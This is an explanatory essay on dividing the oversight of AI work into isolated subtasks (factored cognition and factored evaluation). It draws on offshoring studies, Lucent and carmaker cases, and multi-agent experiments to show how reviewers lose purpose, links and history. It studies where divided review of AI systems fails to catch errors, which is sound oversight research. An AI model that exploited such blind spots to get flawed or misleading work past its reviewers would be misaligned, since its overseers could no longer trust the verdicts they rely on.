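# What context is lost when oversight splits cognitive work into isolated subtasks

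## Dividing work in order to check it, and why offshoring is a test of it

Oversight by decomposition is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too hard for one person to judge. The overseer splits the work, or the checking of it, into subtasks and gives each one to a human or AI reviewer who sees little of the rest. Suppose an AI system delivers a 40-page report recommending that a hospital change its drug supplier. Twelve reviewers each check one part, such as the price comparison, the new supplier's inspection record, or the plan for storing stock. Each returns a verdict, and the hospital's director decides based on the twelve verdicts.

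This arrangement risks losing context, meaning anything outside a piece of work that matters for judging it. Firms that send parts of their office and engineering work to distant teams have taken the same risk for about three decades, and researchers have studied the problems this caused.

### Why overseers want to divide

The director could read forty pages in an afternoon, but checking them means going through invoices, contracts, inspection files and dosing data, and few people have the accounting, legal and pharmaceutical knowledge to do all of that. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses the extreme case, in which no single expert can verify all of an AI system's work. Its method divides the supervision by speciality but leaves the task whole.

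Human reviewers run short of time as well as expertise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Bodkin et al. expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to follow.

Verdicts on narrow questions are also easier to check and to automate. A hospital can put one dosing question to five pharmacists and take a vote, but it will struggle to find five people willing to master the whole report. A model can learn to answer narrow questions from a record of people answering many of them.

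Researchers use the name scalable oversight for the wider field of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge unaided. The term first referred to a narrower problem, the time people must spend giving feedback. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) imagined an office cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but set aside stray phones. The robot could settle each case by asking people whether they had lost anything, but they don't want to be asked all day, so it has to behave well on limited feedback. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a later definition, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), which concerns systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. The hospital has both problems. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented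 case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Dividing work helps people check it only if they find each subtask easier to judge correctly than the whole, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Some subtasks will still call for judgement, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model bears on the safety of another. The paper leaves open how far the condition holds for research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

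### Factored cognition and factored evaluation

Factored cognition is the idea that many people or models can together do hard thinking when each handles a small piece with little context. It is closely tied to iterated amplification, a training method by Paul Christiano. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe the method as a loop in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current AI model answer them, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The model then trains on the original question and the combined answer, so that it learns to produce alone what the person and the copies produced together. Each round brings somewhat harder questions within reach.

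One of their examples is a hundred-page design document and a question about the largest risks in carrying it out. The person in the loop never reads the whole document, but looks at small parts as needed and keeps splitting the question until each remaining piece depends only on isolated facts. The authors write that this step will "hopefully" work, and much depends on whether it does.

Their experiments did not test that hope. They used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program split up the puzzles in place of a person. The authors say the results don't show whether people can break up interesting real tasks. The puzzles are also easy to divide in one respect, because their parts can be answered in isolation. Someone can check whether a link runs from one point to another without knowing the rest of the network,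 but can't judge whether a drug supplier is reliable without knowing what the hospital needs from it.

From 2018, Ought, a non-profit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, tried the idea on people. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines the aim as solving difficult problems through "small and mostly context-free contributions", and offers a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question and can delegate to a hundred fast copies of yourself, each with fifteen minutes of its own. Each copy can also delegate to a hundred more, making ten thousand at the second level. Which questions could you still not answer?

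The first trials used two set-ups, both of which Ought regarded as exploratory. Ought's *Foundations* describes seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten participants split up questions, nearly always from school reading-comprehension tests and usually with 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when divided. In the second set-up, participants worked on programming puzzles in relay, each spending ten minutes and leaving notes for the next person. People made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. Division may not explain the low success rate, since some participants could not have solved the puzzles undivided either.

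In March 2019 the group switched from dividing the task to dividing its evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the change with a grammar exercise in which participants, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, would decide which of two proposed answers was better. Factored evaluation means having different reviewers each judge one step of a piece of work and then combining their verdicts. If the hospital had used factored cognition to produce its report, many people or models would each have written a fragment. Under factored evaluation, the AI system can write the report by any method, and the twelve reviewers check it.

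Ought gave several reasons for the switch to evaluation. If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, rebuilding those answers from fragments wastes that ability. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a finished Sudoku. A model in training can also learn from evaluation which of its attempts were better, whereas a worked example gives it only one good attempt. Finally, dividing up the work of any interesting task required enormous trees of questions and subquestions. The switch did not solve this last problem. One evaluation tree ran for over two months, with 195 assignments and 22 participants, without answering its top question.

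Debate and recursive reward modelling are related to factored evaluation. In debate, AI systems argue for competing answers before a human judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants trained on simpler tasks help a person evaluate harder ones.

### What a reviewer of one part can lack

The hospital's reviewers could each be careful and competent and still go wrong, for want of at least five kinds of context.

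One kind of context that can be lost is the purpose of the work. Suppose the hospital began looking for a new supplier because it ran out of two antibiotics last winter. The reviewer with the price comparison checks the sums, finds a saving of 8% and passes the page. The sums are correct, but they don't show whether the drugs would arrive, which is what the hospital wanted to know.

Background know-how is what people in a trade know that isn't written on the page. Suppose the new supplier sells one injectable drug at twice the usual concentration. A reviewer who compares active ingredients would conclude that the product is the same, but a ward pharmacist would foresee nurses drawing up their usual volume and giving a double dose.

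Reviewers also lose the links between pieces. The 8% saving depends on monthly bulk orders, but twenty pages later the storage plan depends on weekly deliveries, because the cold room is small. The two parts contradict each other, but each makes sense on its own and no reviewer sees both.

Surrounding evidence is the material around a statement that changes how to read it. The report accurately quotes the supplier's last inspection as finding no critical deficiencies. The reviewer does not have the inspectors' file, where the next sentence lists six major deficiencies. Ought (2020) had the same problem with film reviews, where judges who saw only short quotations misread some of them.

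History is what happened before the piece reached the reviewer. The hospital dropped this same supplier five years ago over late deliveries, but the delivery record in the report goes back only two years. Ought's relay programmers also lacked history. When they took over a stranger's half-finished code, they could not be confident that earlier programmers had made no mistakes, and sometimes the code did contain them.

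These categories overlap. The broken link between bulk orders and cold storage could also count as a gap in know-how, since an experienced stock manager might have suspected it from the price page alone. Sorting the gaps is useful mainly because it shows who could fill each one. The director knows the purpose, the ward staff have the know-how, and another reviewer has the storage plan.

Whether anyone can pass along the missing context depends on its form. In *Transformational Technologies and the Creation of New Work Practices*, a study of engineers who sent work abroad, Leonardi and Bailey (2008) distinguish between explicit, implicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge exists in words, figures or rules, like the formula in a spreadsheet cell. Implicit knowledge is what nobody has stated but somebody could, and it is often embodied in a file, model or design. Tacit knowledge is what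 a person uses but cannot fully put into words.

Their example of implicit knowledge comes from engineering software that divides a digital model of a part into a mesh of small shapes to calculate how the part behaves. If the mesh is fine in one area and coarse elsewhere, an experienced engineer can tell without a note in the file that the analysis is meant for the fine area, because smaller shapes give more precise results.

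In the hospital, the prices are explicit knowledge. Suppose the purchasing office keeps thirty drugs on a separate tab of its spreadsheet because they have no substitute. That reason is implicit, and someone could make it explicit in one sentence if they thought to. The head pharmacist's feeling that the supplier's salesman promises too much may be tacit, in which case no brief could convey it, however long. Implicit knowledge is probably the riskiest of the three for an overseer, because the sender has handed over the file and may reasonably believe that it includes the knowledge.

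### Offshoring as the test case

Offshoring means moving work to another country. Kenney, Massini and Murtha (2009), in *Offshoring administrative and technical work*, count both work a firm moves to its own foreign offices, which they call captive offshoring, and work it hands to an unrelated foreign supplier. Business process outsourcing, or BPO, means paying a supplier to run an office process such as claims handling, payroll or customer support. The supplier may be foreign or domestic, so BPO only partly overlaps with offshoring.

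Factories had been moving abroad since the 1960s, but office and technical work followed much later. Until the mid-1990s, few researchers imagined that it could move on any scale. Digital files and cheap telecommunications changed that by letting a firm send a drawing or a set of accounts across the world and use the result when it came back. Call centres, software, engineering, procurement and even research moved abroad. Kenney and colleagues note that nearly all of these jobs went to people with a college education. The industry is still large. In the Philippines alone, it employed about 1.9 million people and earned US$40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

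The closest match to divided oversight is what Leonardi and Bailey call task-based offshoring. Carmakers used to send the entire engineering design of a vehicle abroad, which kept most of the dependencies inside one team. Shared digital files let them send single tasks that took a few hours, such as building one computational model. Experts at home and less experienced colleagues abroad then worked on the same job, and the colleagues abroad had to make sense of files without knowing their history or intended use. Clients could end up explaining things they had never needed to tell the person at the next desk.

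An overseer who divides an evaluation is in much the same position as the client.

| Offshoring | Divided oversight | The hospital report |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Overseer | The director |
| Brief | Subtask prompt | "Check the sums in this price comparison" |
| Supplier's worker | Isolated reviewer | A person or model with only the price pages |
| Returned work | Verdict | "Correct" |

The people who proposed dividing cognitive work themselves drew on human organisations. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* compares its scheme to a company where each manager evaluates only their own reports, with help from other teams. Christiano and colleagues compare coordinating copies of a model to organising a team, and cite the success of human organisations to support their key assumption that a coordinated group can do better than one member alone. They also list reasons why copies of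 a model should be easier to coordinate than people: the copies can work one after another, the collaboration need not be efficient, and there are no office politics. They do not list missing context among the problems they expect to avoid. If the success of organisations is evidence for dividing work, then the results of offshoring, where organisations divided work most finely and sent it furthest away, should also count as evidence.

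Offshoring mostly divides the work of producing something, while factored evaluation divides the work of judging it. A person may need more or less context to judge a piece than to produce it. The later sections test the comparison, stage by stage, against experiments on judging.

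## Dividing the task: dependencies the division hides

The director has to decide how to divide the hospital report before anyone can check a part of it. Dividing it by chapter sent the bulk orders and the cold room to different reviewers. If one reviewer had received everything about deliveries, from every chapter, they would probably have noticed that a month's stock doesn't fit in the cold room.

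### What makes a good cut

In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, described many complex systems as nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts within each subsystem affect each other strongly but the subsystems affect each other only weakly. He gave the example of a building with well-insulated rooms. Heat spreads through one room in hours but takes days to pass through the walls, so an engineer can predict a room's temperature this afternoon without considering the room next door, but has to consider both rooms to predict it for the end of the week. A good division keeps strongly linked parts together and separates only weakly linked ones, but some weak links between the separated parts remain.

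A decade later, the software engineer David Parnas asked how to split a program among several programmers. Herbsleb and Grinter (1999), in *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, quote his definition of a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". In a good design, programmers can make decisions about one module without knowing the decisions behind the others. Parnas's method for this is information hiding, in which each module hides one decision from the others, preferably one that is likely to change. If only one module depends on how the program stores dates, its programmer can change the storage format without anyone else having to change their code.

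Parnas warned against dividing a program along the steps of its flowchart, because a decision such as the choice of storage format usually affects many steps. Factored evaluation also divides work into steps, so it risks the same mistake. In the hospital report, the frequency of deliveries affects the price comparison, the contract and the storage plan, so dividing the report by chapter spreads one decision across three reviewers.

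Designers manage the remaining links with interfaces. An interface describes how modules interact, and in an organisation it can be a schedule or a standard procedure (Srikanth and Puranam, 2014, *The Firm as a Coordination System*). The director could have told all twelve reviewers to assume one delivery a week. The price reviewer would then have seen that the discount for monthly orders doesn't apply. But people can write an interface only for a link they know about, and in innovative work the links are often unknown or still changing.

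Engineers chart dependencies in a matrix that lists the parts as both rows and columns and marks each pair of parts that depend on each other. Here is one for five parts of the hospital report.

| | Prices | Product list | Inspections | Storage plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Product list** | Written | | | |
| **Inspections** | | | | |
| **Storage plan** | Hidden | Written | | |
| **Ward training** | | Written | | |

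The report states three of the links. Prices refer to listed products, some products need refrigeration, and nurses need training on the new products. The inspection record has no links in this small example, so a separate reviewer can safely take it. Prices and storage should be reviewed together because both depend on the delivery schedule, but the report doesn't mention this link. The director fills in the matrix from the report, so would leave that cell blank, as with unrelated parts.

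The twelve parts form 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2). Suppose the report states ten links outright and, as a guess for illustration, 5% of the other 56 pairs are also linked. The report then contains about three unstated dependencies (56 × 0.05 = 2.8), and no reviewer sees both of the parts involved in any of them. Even at a rate of 1%, with links falling at random, there would be a 43% chance of at least one hidden dependency.

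Dividing the task more finely cannot reduce the number of links between parts. If the director halves each of 12 parts, the resulting 24 parts make 276 pairs. A smaller share of those pairs may be linked, because each part contains less, but every old link still connects two of the new parts. Halving also sends some facts that used to reach the same reviewer to different ones.

Three parts can also conflict even when any two of them are compatible. Suppose the storage plan, the training plan and the stock checks each need the same pharmacist for two days a week. Any two fit into a five-day week, but all three need six days. Twelve parts make 220 groups of three, far more than a director could check by hand.

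### Links between offshore and home teams

Offshored processes have the same problem on a larger scale. A payroll team abroad calculates pay, but it depends on people at home for the hours, sick leave and new contracts. *Integrating distributed work* (Srikanth and Puranam, 2011) surveyed 126 offshored business processes and found that performance could suffer when the work abroad depended on work at home. Firms reduced the damage by making processes more modular, keeping the two sites in communication, and building common ground, the knowledge that people share and know they share.

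Common ground worked as a mechanism distinct from modular design and communication. Two payroll teams that have been through a year-end together can each predict what the other will do when a bonus arrives late, without calling each other. Srikanth and Puranam suspect that firms invest too little in common ground. Their evidence is a survey, though, and firms that build it may also be better managed in other ways.

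London Business School's *Why coordination not knowledge transfer is the key to successful offshoring*, a summary of the research, adds that coordination once the process was running mattered more to success than the initial transfer of knowledge to the offshore team. This is awkward for an overseer, because a subtask prompt is a one-off transfer of knowledge. Isolated reviewers can't communicate with each other and have little chance to build common ground, so the overseer has to rely mostly on modular design. Copies of one AI model may already have some common ground because they share their training, and Puranam recommends using teams who have trained in the same ways. But each copy still wouldn't know what the others had read.

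Letting everyone talk can also cause problems. In *Failing to Estimate the Costs of Offshoring*, Larsen argues that when firms misjudge the cost of moving an activity abroad, the activity suffers because managers are distracted and resources go to the wrong places. Larsen also argues that modularity reduces this effect, while ongoing communication makes it worse, plausibly because communication needs managers' attention, which is already scarce when a move has gone over budget.

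How much communication a link needs depends on the kind of link. Organisation theorists of the 1960s and 1970s classified interdependence by how work flows between people. The loosest kind is pooled interdependence, as in a call centre where agents each take their own calls and the firm adds up the results. Links are tighter when one person's output is another's input, tighter still when work goes back and forth, and tightest when everyone works on the same thing at once.

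Kumar, van Fenema and von Glinow (2008), in *Offshoring and the global distribution of work*, tested this scheme on short cases from 14 years of research into globally distributed work and judged it inadequate. They added three concepts:

- **Integration interdependence** arises because parts are useful only when they fit together. Nobody can wear a diamond without the ring or drive an engine block without the car.
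- **Hand-offs** are the points where work passes between sites. They go wrong when a team throws its output "over the wall" without checking whether the next team has received or understood it.
- **Stickiness** is the difficulty of moving information to the person who needs it in a form that person can use. The conversation between a gourmet and a sommelier is very sticky, so it would be hard to replace with a form.

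The twelve reviewers have integration interdependence even though they pass no work to each other. They are judging parts of a single plan, and the hospital can't act on the price pages without also acting on the storage plan. The older scheme makes this arrangement look safe because it classes the reviewers' interdependence as merely pooled. The director would miss the integration interdependence by looking only at who sends work to whom.

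### A software project split between Britain and Germany

Herbsleb and Grinter studied a Lucent Technologies telecommunications project that was split mainly between one site in Britain and one in Germany. In ten initial interviews, managers and technical leads identified integration, the work of assembling the product from its components, as a source of trouble. Eight further interviews focused on integration, which turned out to have been the most difficult part of the project.

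Lucent had followed the usual advice for dividing software. Each component belonged to a single site, and the teams wrote interface specifications with diagrams of the messages that components would exchange. But the specifications left out many essential details, including message types and assumptions about performance, and the developers filled the gaps with guesses. They also wrote simulators of the other components so they could test their code before those components were ready. Each simulator reflected what its developers believed about the other team's code. The components therefore passed their separate tests, and developers discovered some of the clashes only when they tried to run the real components together.

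Similarly, a reviewer who sees only the price page of the hospital report must assume something about deliveries to judge whether the 8% saving is real. The page will probably be consistent with whatever the reviewer assumes.

More detailed specifications would have solved only part of Lucent's problem. Developers often foresaw a clash and settled it with the people responsible for the other component. Many of these agreements depended on what the developers had learned while designing, so nobody could have written them down at the start. Developers usually didn't document them afterwards either. One developer had agreed with another team that its component would check all data before sending it to his. The testers didn't know this, fed his component bad data, and filed a series of bug reports.

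Developers discovered other conflicts by luck. In a casual conversation, one developer learned that he and a co-worker had made contradictory assumptions about which circuit board would carry a particular chip. They resolved the conflict in minutes, but neither had raised the subject earlier because neither knew they disagreed. Isolated reviewers don't have such conversations. A rule allowing questions when something is unclear would not have helped these developers, since nothing seemed unclear to them.

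At Lucent, the board that approved software changes drew its members almost entirely from one site. They could not predict how changes to the code they knew would affect the code they didn't, and for a long time they were unaware of the problems they were causing. Adding one architect from the other site largely fixed this.

The project also had a new product, a new British site, and teams that had different native languages and at first didn't trust each other. Division was probably not the only cause of the trouble, but it made the other problems harder to fix. Herbsleb and Grinter advise firms to split only products, or parts of products, that are well understood and whose plans and interfaces are likely to stay stable.

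Research projects seldom meet that condition. Patel, Parida and colleagues (2018), in *Task equivocality and process modularity in R&D offshore collaboration projects*, collected data on 86 collaborations between two business units of a large European firm and firms in India. They expected modular processes to reduce task equivocality, their term for team members interpreting the same task in competing ways. Unlike uncertainty, which more information can reduce, equivocality arises when people have the information but disagree about what it means.

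Modularity alone was not associated with less equivocality. As processes became more modular, however, experience of offshore collaboration and greater effort to make tacit knowledge explicit and share it were both associated with clearer tasks. Patel and colleagues call the findings preliminary. They don't contradict the survey of 126 business processes, which measured performance rather than clarity, but they point to a problem with dividing the evaluation of AI research. If reviewers disagree about what would make an experiment relevant to another model's safety, giving each of them a smaller piece of the experiment won't resolve the disagreement.

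### AI agents that share a task

Developers increasingly split work between AI agents, language models that work in steps and use tools such as a browser or code editor. Often a model decides how to divide the task. Letting it decide suits varied tasks that have no standard breakdown, but Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* that the model may skip necessary subtasks or add irrelevant ones. A skipped subtask is especially dangerous in oversight. If nobody is assigned to check whether the supplier can deliver, the director receives eleven favourable verdicts and no sign that a twelfth is missing.

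Whether agents do better together depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four types of team across six benchmarks. In one type of team, the agents worked in isolation and the system joined their outputs. In the others, they talked to each other, worked under a coordinating agent, or did both. The study tested 260 configurations and gave single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. The table gives the change in performance relative to a single agent, from the worst type of team to the best.

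| Kind of task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, a single agent searched the news and then company filings, and never searched widely enough. A team could search both in parallel. The average score rose from 35% with a single agent to 63% with a team and a coordinating agent, and even isolated agents did much better than a single agent. The subtasks were close to what Simon had in mind, since an agent can learn much from a company's filings without knowing what another has found in the news.

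The planning tasks were to craft objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A team under a coordinating agent assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had real work. Isolated agents scored worst, at 17%, compared with 57% for a single agent.

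Missing context explains only part of these losses. The total computing budget was fixed, so each agent in a team had less, and messages used up some of it. The newest models in the main experiments, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. Better models may strengthen the case for using a single agent, since adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent scored above 45%. Kim and colleagues predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, which suggests that a task's features are a good guide to whether to divide it.

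*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identified fourteen types of failure in seven multi-agent systems, based on human experts' study of the systems' records on more than 200 tasks. Some agents withheld information that others needed, and some ignored what another agent had told them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports one breakdown in which about 42% of failures came from specification and system design, such as ambiguous roles, and another 37% came from misalignment between agents, including conflicting assumptions and context that never got passed on. Letting agents talk isn't enough to prevent such misalignment, because according to *ToMAS* (2026), they often exchange messages successfully and still fail to combine what each of them knows.

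Programming offers a more exact test, because researchers can run the same checks on each piece alone and on the combination. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a service that stores prices. One agent makes it faster by keeping a copy of each price it looks up, and has the existing update function delete the copy whenever a price changes. Another agent, unaware of the copies, adds a function that changes many prices at once in the main database. Each addition works alone, and the two combine without conflicting edits to the code. But after the new function lowers an item's price from 100 to 80, the service still returns 100.

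To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues built tasks around 12 functions from Django, a widely used web framework. A script changed how a function worked while an agent, unaware of the change, wrote code that relied on the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When agents redid 417 pairs of changes from Django's history, combining the changes caused a failure in only one run in 834. The researchers had deliberately put conflicts into the built tasks, whereas developers had reviewed the historical changes and may have removed any conflicts. The rate for unreviewed parallel work could therefore lie almost anywhere between the two results.

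Repairing such conflicts afterwards is hard. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), coding agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, succeeded on 51% to 54% of complementary tasks. On contradictory tasks, they succeeded 10% to 16% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the changes. Having a model reconcile the changes made no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.8. It helped some open-weight models, but their best result from parallel work on contradictory tasks was 28%, compared with 60% when one agent finished before handing over to the next.

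Warnings during the work may come too late, because agents write code within seconds. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats coordination as scheduling, in which a planner assigns agents separate areas of the code and sets the order for merging their changes. This resembles Parnas's approach and has the same weakness, since changes can clash even when the agents edit different files, as Xia and colleagues point out.

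These failure rates don't carry over directly to reviewers. Coding agents create conflicts by building on different assumptions, but isolated reviewers can't add a contradiction to the hospital report because they don't write any of it. Isolation only makes an existing contradiction harder to find, and if a single AI system wrote the whole report, it may have kept the parts consistent. If a team of agents wrote the report in parallel, they would be most likely to go wrong at the boundaries between their parts, and isolated reviewers assigned the same parts wouldn't see across those boundaries. The director could reduce that risk by dividing the review differently from the writing.

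More capable reviewers wouldn't necessarily help, because they would still see only one side of the dependency. *Global Coherence* (2026) reports experiments in which each agent's work was correct taken alone but the team's result was wrong. Changing how the models reasoned did not remove the failures, but ensuring that an agent had the missing information did. Similarly, Xia and colleagues rescued 82% of the runs on the Django functions with a short message describing the other agent's change. They could write that message because they had made the change themselves and knew which function it affected. To write a similar message, the hospital's director would first have to find out that the price of a drug depends on the size of a cold room.

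## Writing the brief: knowledge the sender leaves out

The director already knows some of the context a reviewer needs. For example, the director knows that the hospital ran out of two antibiotics last winter, and could have told the price reviewer in one sentence. Senders often leave out such sentences, partly because people don't notice when they are using what they know. A purchasing officer who has read drug quotations for ten years sees that a price excludes delivery and adds the cost of refrigerated transport without thinking. If the director asks the officer to write instructions for checking a quotation, the officer will probably include the steps that take effort and leave out that one.

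In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins calls this problem "mismatched saliences". The person with the knowledge doesn't mention it because they don't realise the other person needs it. The reviewer may not ask either, because a quotation without transport costs looks complete to someone who has never bought refrigerated drugs.

Senders also have to foresee problems that someone doing the work could handle as they arose. Suppose each of the report's twelve parts could raise eight problems, such as a discontinued product or a price in another currency, and each problem has a one in four chance of arising. Someone checking all twelve parts would meet and settle about 24 problems. The director doesn't know in advance which ones will arise, so has to write instructions for all 96. A director who foresees nine problems in ten will still miss about ten of the 96, and the reviewers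 will run into two or three of those.

### A carmaker sends its crash tests to India

Leonardi and Bailey watched engineers struggle with both difficulties at a large American carmaker, which they call International Automobile Corporation. In 2003 the firm opened a centre in India that had no vehicles of its own and did digital engineering for its other centres. They followed the work that performance engineers in the United States and Mexico sent there. Performance engineers turn designers' drawings into simulation models, run a virtual crash, and tell the designers whether the vehicle passed.

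Managers expected this work to be easy to send abroad because it was digital. One compared it to mailing a bumper overseas, except that "the postage is free". The engineers in India had the same type and level of degree as their colleagues and were fully proficient in the same software. The US managers concluded that the engineers in India would need only the details of each assignment, which would fit on a brief request form.

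The engineers in India did have less job experience, though, and most had spent less time at the firm. Most had also grown up in families without a car, and many had never driven one.

Engineers at the Mexican centre dealt directly with engineers in India when they sent them tasks, while those at the US centre went through three coordinators. The US centre had bought such work from Indian consulting firms before the centre in India opened, and the coordinators had started out as those firms' representatives. US managers thought the role was unnecessary now that the engineers in India worked for the firm itself, and were working to abolish it.

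Leonardi and Bailey's team spent a total of 10.5 months observing engineers and coordinators at the three sites, and interviewed 65 people. They also surveyed all 122 engineers in the US and Mexico who had sent work to India, and 118 replied. A manager at each sending centre gave them a two-year log of offshored tasks, 163 in all.

The brief request form turned out to be far from enough. Five work practices grew up around it:

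| Practice | What it involved | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining requirements | Spelling out the analysis, the model to build and what to do about likely problems | Mexican engineers, US coordinators |
| Monitoring progress | Calling and emailing to catch delays and misunderstandings early | Mexican engineers, US coordinators |
| Fixing returns | Inspecting finished work and repairing it | Mexican engineers, US coordinators |
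| Routing tasks | Sending work when the Indian centre had people free | US coordinators |
| Filtering quality | Comparing returned work with the requirements and sending back what fell short | US coordinators |

One engineer in Mexico described how his briefs became more detailed. He began with the standard form, but the jobs always came back with problems. Emails followed by phone calls worked better, though something was still missing. Slides with pictures of his earlier models and arrows pointing to the features that mattered worked best, but he said they took "a hell of a lot of time". He used slides because the engineering software had no way to attach such explanations to a model.

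Engineers couldn't write one good brief and reuse it, because each vehicle had its own design and its own emerging faults. They also had to tell the Indian engineers how to change the model if a particular result or error appeared. If they had kept the task, they would have thought about only the errors that came up.

According to the logs, the sending engineer spent an average of 4.5 hours communicating about each task and 5.5 hours reworking what came back. Together, these equal about an eighth of the roughly 77 hours that senders had expected the average task to take. The figures varied widely from task to task and include estimates. They also leave out the US coordinators' hours, so the firm spent more time in total.

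### Technically sound and wrong for the purpose

A coordinator showed the researchers a model that had just come back from India. It was for a frontal crash test, which needs a fine mesh only at the front of the car, but the Indian engineer had used the same five-millimetre mesh on the rear door. The extra detail would have made the calculation take far longer without adding anything useful. The coordinator expected to spend three or four hours fixing the model and said, "I thought I was clear about this". The engineer either didn't know that the model was for a frontal test or didn't know what such a test requires.

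Another engineer in India had to model a truck's fuel system. He built one side and used the software's mirror function to produce the other. This saved time, but it gave the truck a fuel door on each side. A truck has only one, which few people would think to mention in a brief.

The software automatically checked models for errors, but the checks could not detect when a technically sound model failed to meet the needs of the analysis. For example, recognizing that a fine mesh on a rear door is a mistake requires knowing what the model is for. An overseer who automates narrow checks should expect them to miss the same kind of problem.

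The US coordinators fixed many errors themselves and sent other work back to India until it met the requirements. They believed their job was to make offshoring seamless for the US engineers, a habit from the years when they had to sell their consulting firms' services. As a result, the US engineers, one of whom said offshoring had been "pretty easy", rarely saw a model as it first came back and had little idea how much had been wrong with it.

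Their managers were also largely unaware of this work, and were trying to abolish the role while the coordinators were still turning short requests into full briefs and fixing the errors that came back.

Some of the Mexican engineers attributed the errors to carelessness or poor skills. One wondered whether to send work at all if he would have to fix it. The coordinators, who knew Indian engineering firms from the inside, were more inclined to blame tight deadlines.

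US engineers rated offshoring much higher than Mexican engineers did for quality, speed and time saved. They also rated individual tasks higher in the logs, although tasks from the two centres ran late by similar amounts. Leonardi and Bailey attribute the higher ratings to the US engineers not having to do the briefing, chasing and fixing.

Judging from the logs, the time saved seems to only partly explain the US engineers' satisfaction. They were probably also satisfied because there were errors they never saw. The published statistics imply that they still spent about eight hours per task on communication and rework, compared with about thirteen in Mexico. But the Mexican tasks were much larger, averaging 126 expected hours against 50, so the US engineers spent more time relative to the size of the task.

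An overseer could also be pleased with the results without knowing that reviewers had misread their briefs. Suppose the director has an AI assistant that hands out the twelve subtasks, rejects answers that miss the point, asks again, and delivers only the twelve accepted verdicts. If five reviewers misread their briefs the first time, the director should know, because others may have misread theirs in ways the assistant didn't catch. Keeping the rejected answers would at least preserve the evidence.

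The coordinators were also limited as intermediaries because they weren't experts in every speciality they handled. A question from India went through the coordinator to the engineer who had sent the task, and the answer came back the same way. One Indian engineer worried that a coordinator with a background in structures might not understand a crash task. Leonardi and Bailey conclude that the coordinators were good at passing on information about workloads and deadlines but acted as "knowledge blockers" when the missing knowledge was technical.

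For this reason the Indian engineers preferred working with Mexico. They could study a model, ask its maker why it looked that way, and use the answer in the next task. The sending engineers preferred the US arrangement because teaching took time from their own work. Leonardi and Bailey suggest that firms begin with direct contact and bring in coordinators once the offshore staff have learned enough. An isolated reviewer who does one subtask and leaves never learns enough to reach that stage. An AI reviewer that starts afresh each time doesn't either, unless its developers store the lessons or train the model on them.

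It is uncertain how far the carmaker's troubles would recur with well-informed reviewers. Leonardi and Bailey call the gap in expertise a strong contributor and leave open the possibility that equally experienced engineers would have had few problems. A current AI model's general knowledge includes the fact that a truck has one fuel door, so that knowledge would probably have prevented the fuel-door error. It might not have prevented the mesh error, because somebody would still have to tell the AI that the vehicle model was for a frontal crash test.

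### What a better brief can fix

Leonardi and Bailey thought the engineers could have put the missing knowledge into words. Detailed instructions from Mexico were indistinguishable from detailed instructions from the US, which suggests that the knowledge didn't depend on local circumstances or jargon. The senders struggled mainly because there was so much of it. Leonardi and Bailey compared this to the "common-sense problem" in AI research, the difficulty of spelling out every basic step of a practice for a person or machine with little prior knowledge of it.

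Other knowledge is harder to write down, and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit. Collins argues in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* that the term covers three kinds of knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe with effort but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realize that others need to be told. It is close to what Leonardi and Bailey call implicit knowledge. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Collins thinks science might one day describe somatic knowledge fully, but he sees no way, given what is known now, to do the same for collective knowledge.

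A better brief can supply relational knowledge, and somatic knowledge matters little to someone reviewing a document. Collective knowledge is the main obstacle for an overseer, because it often includes the standard for what is good enough. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baker's work, but they can't judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable.

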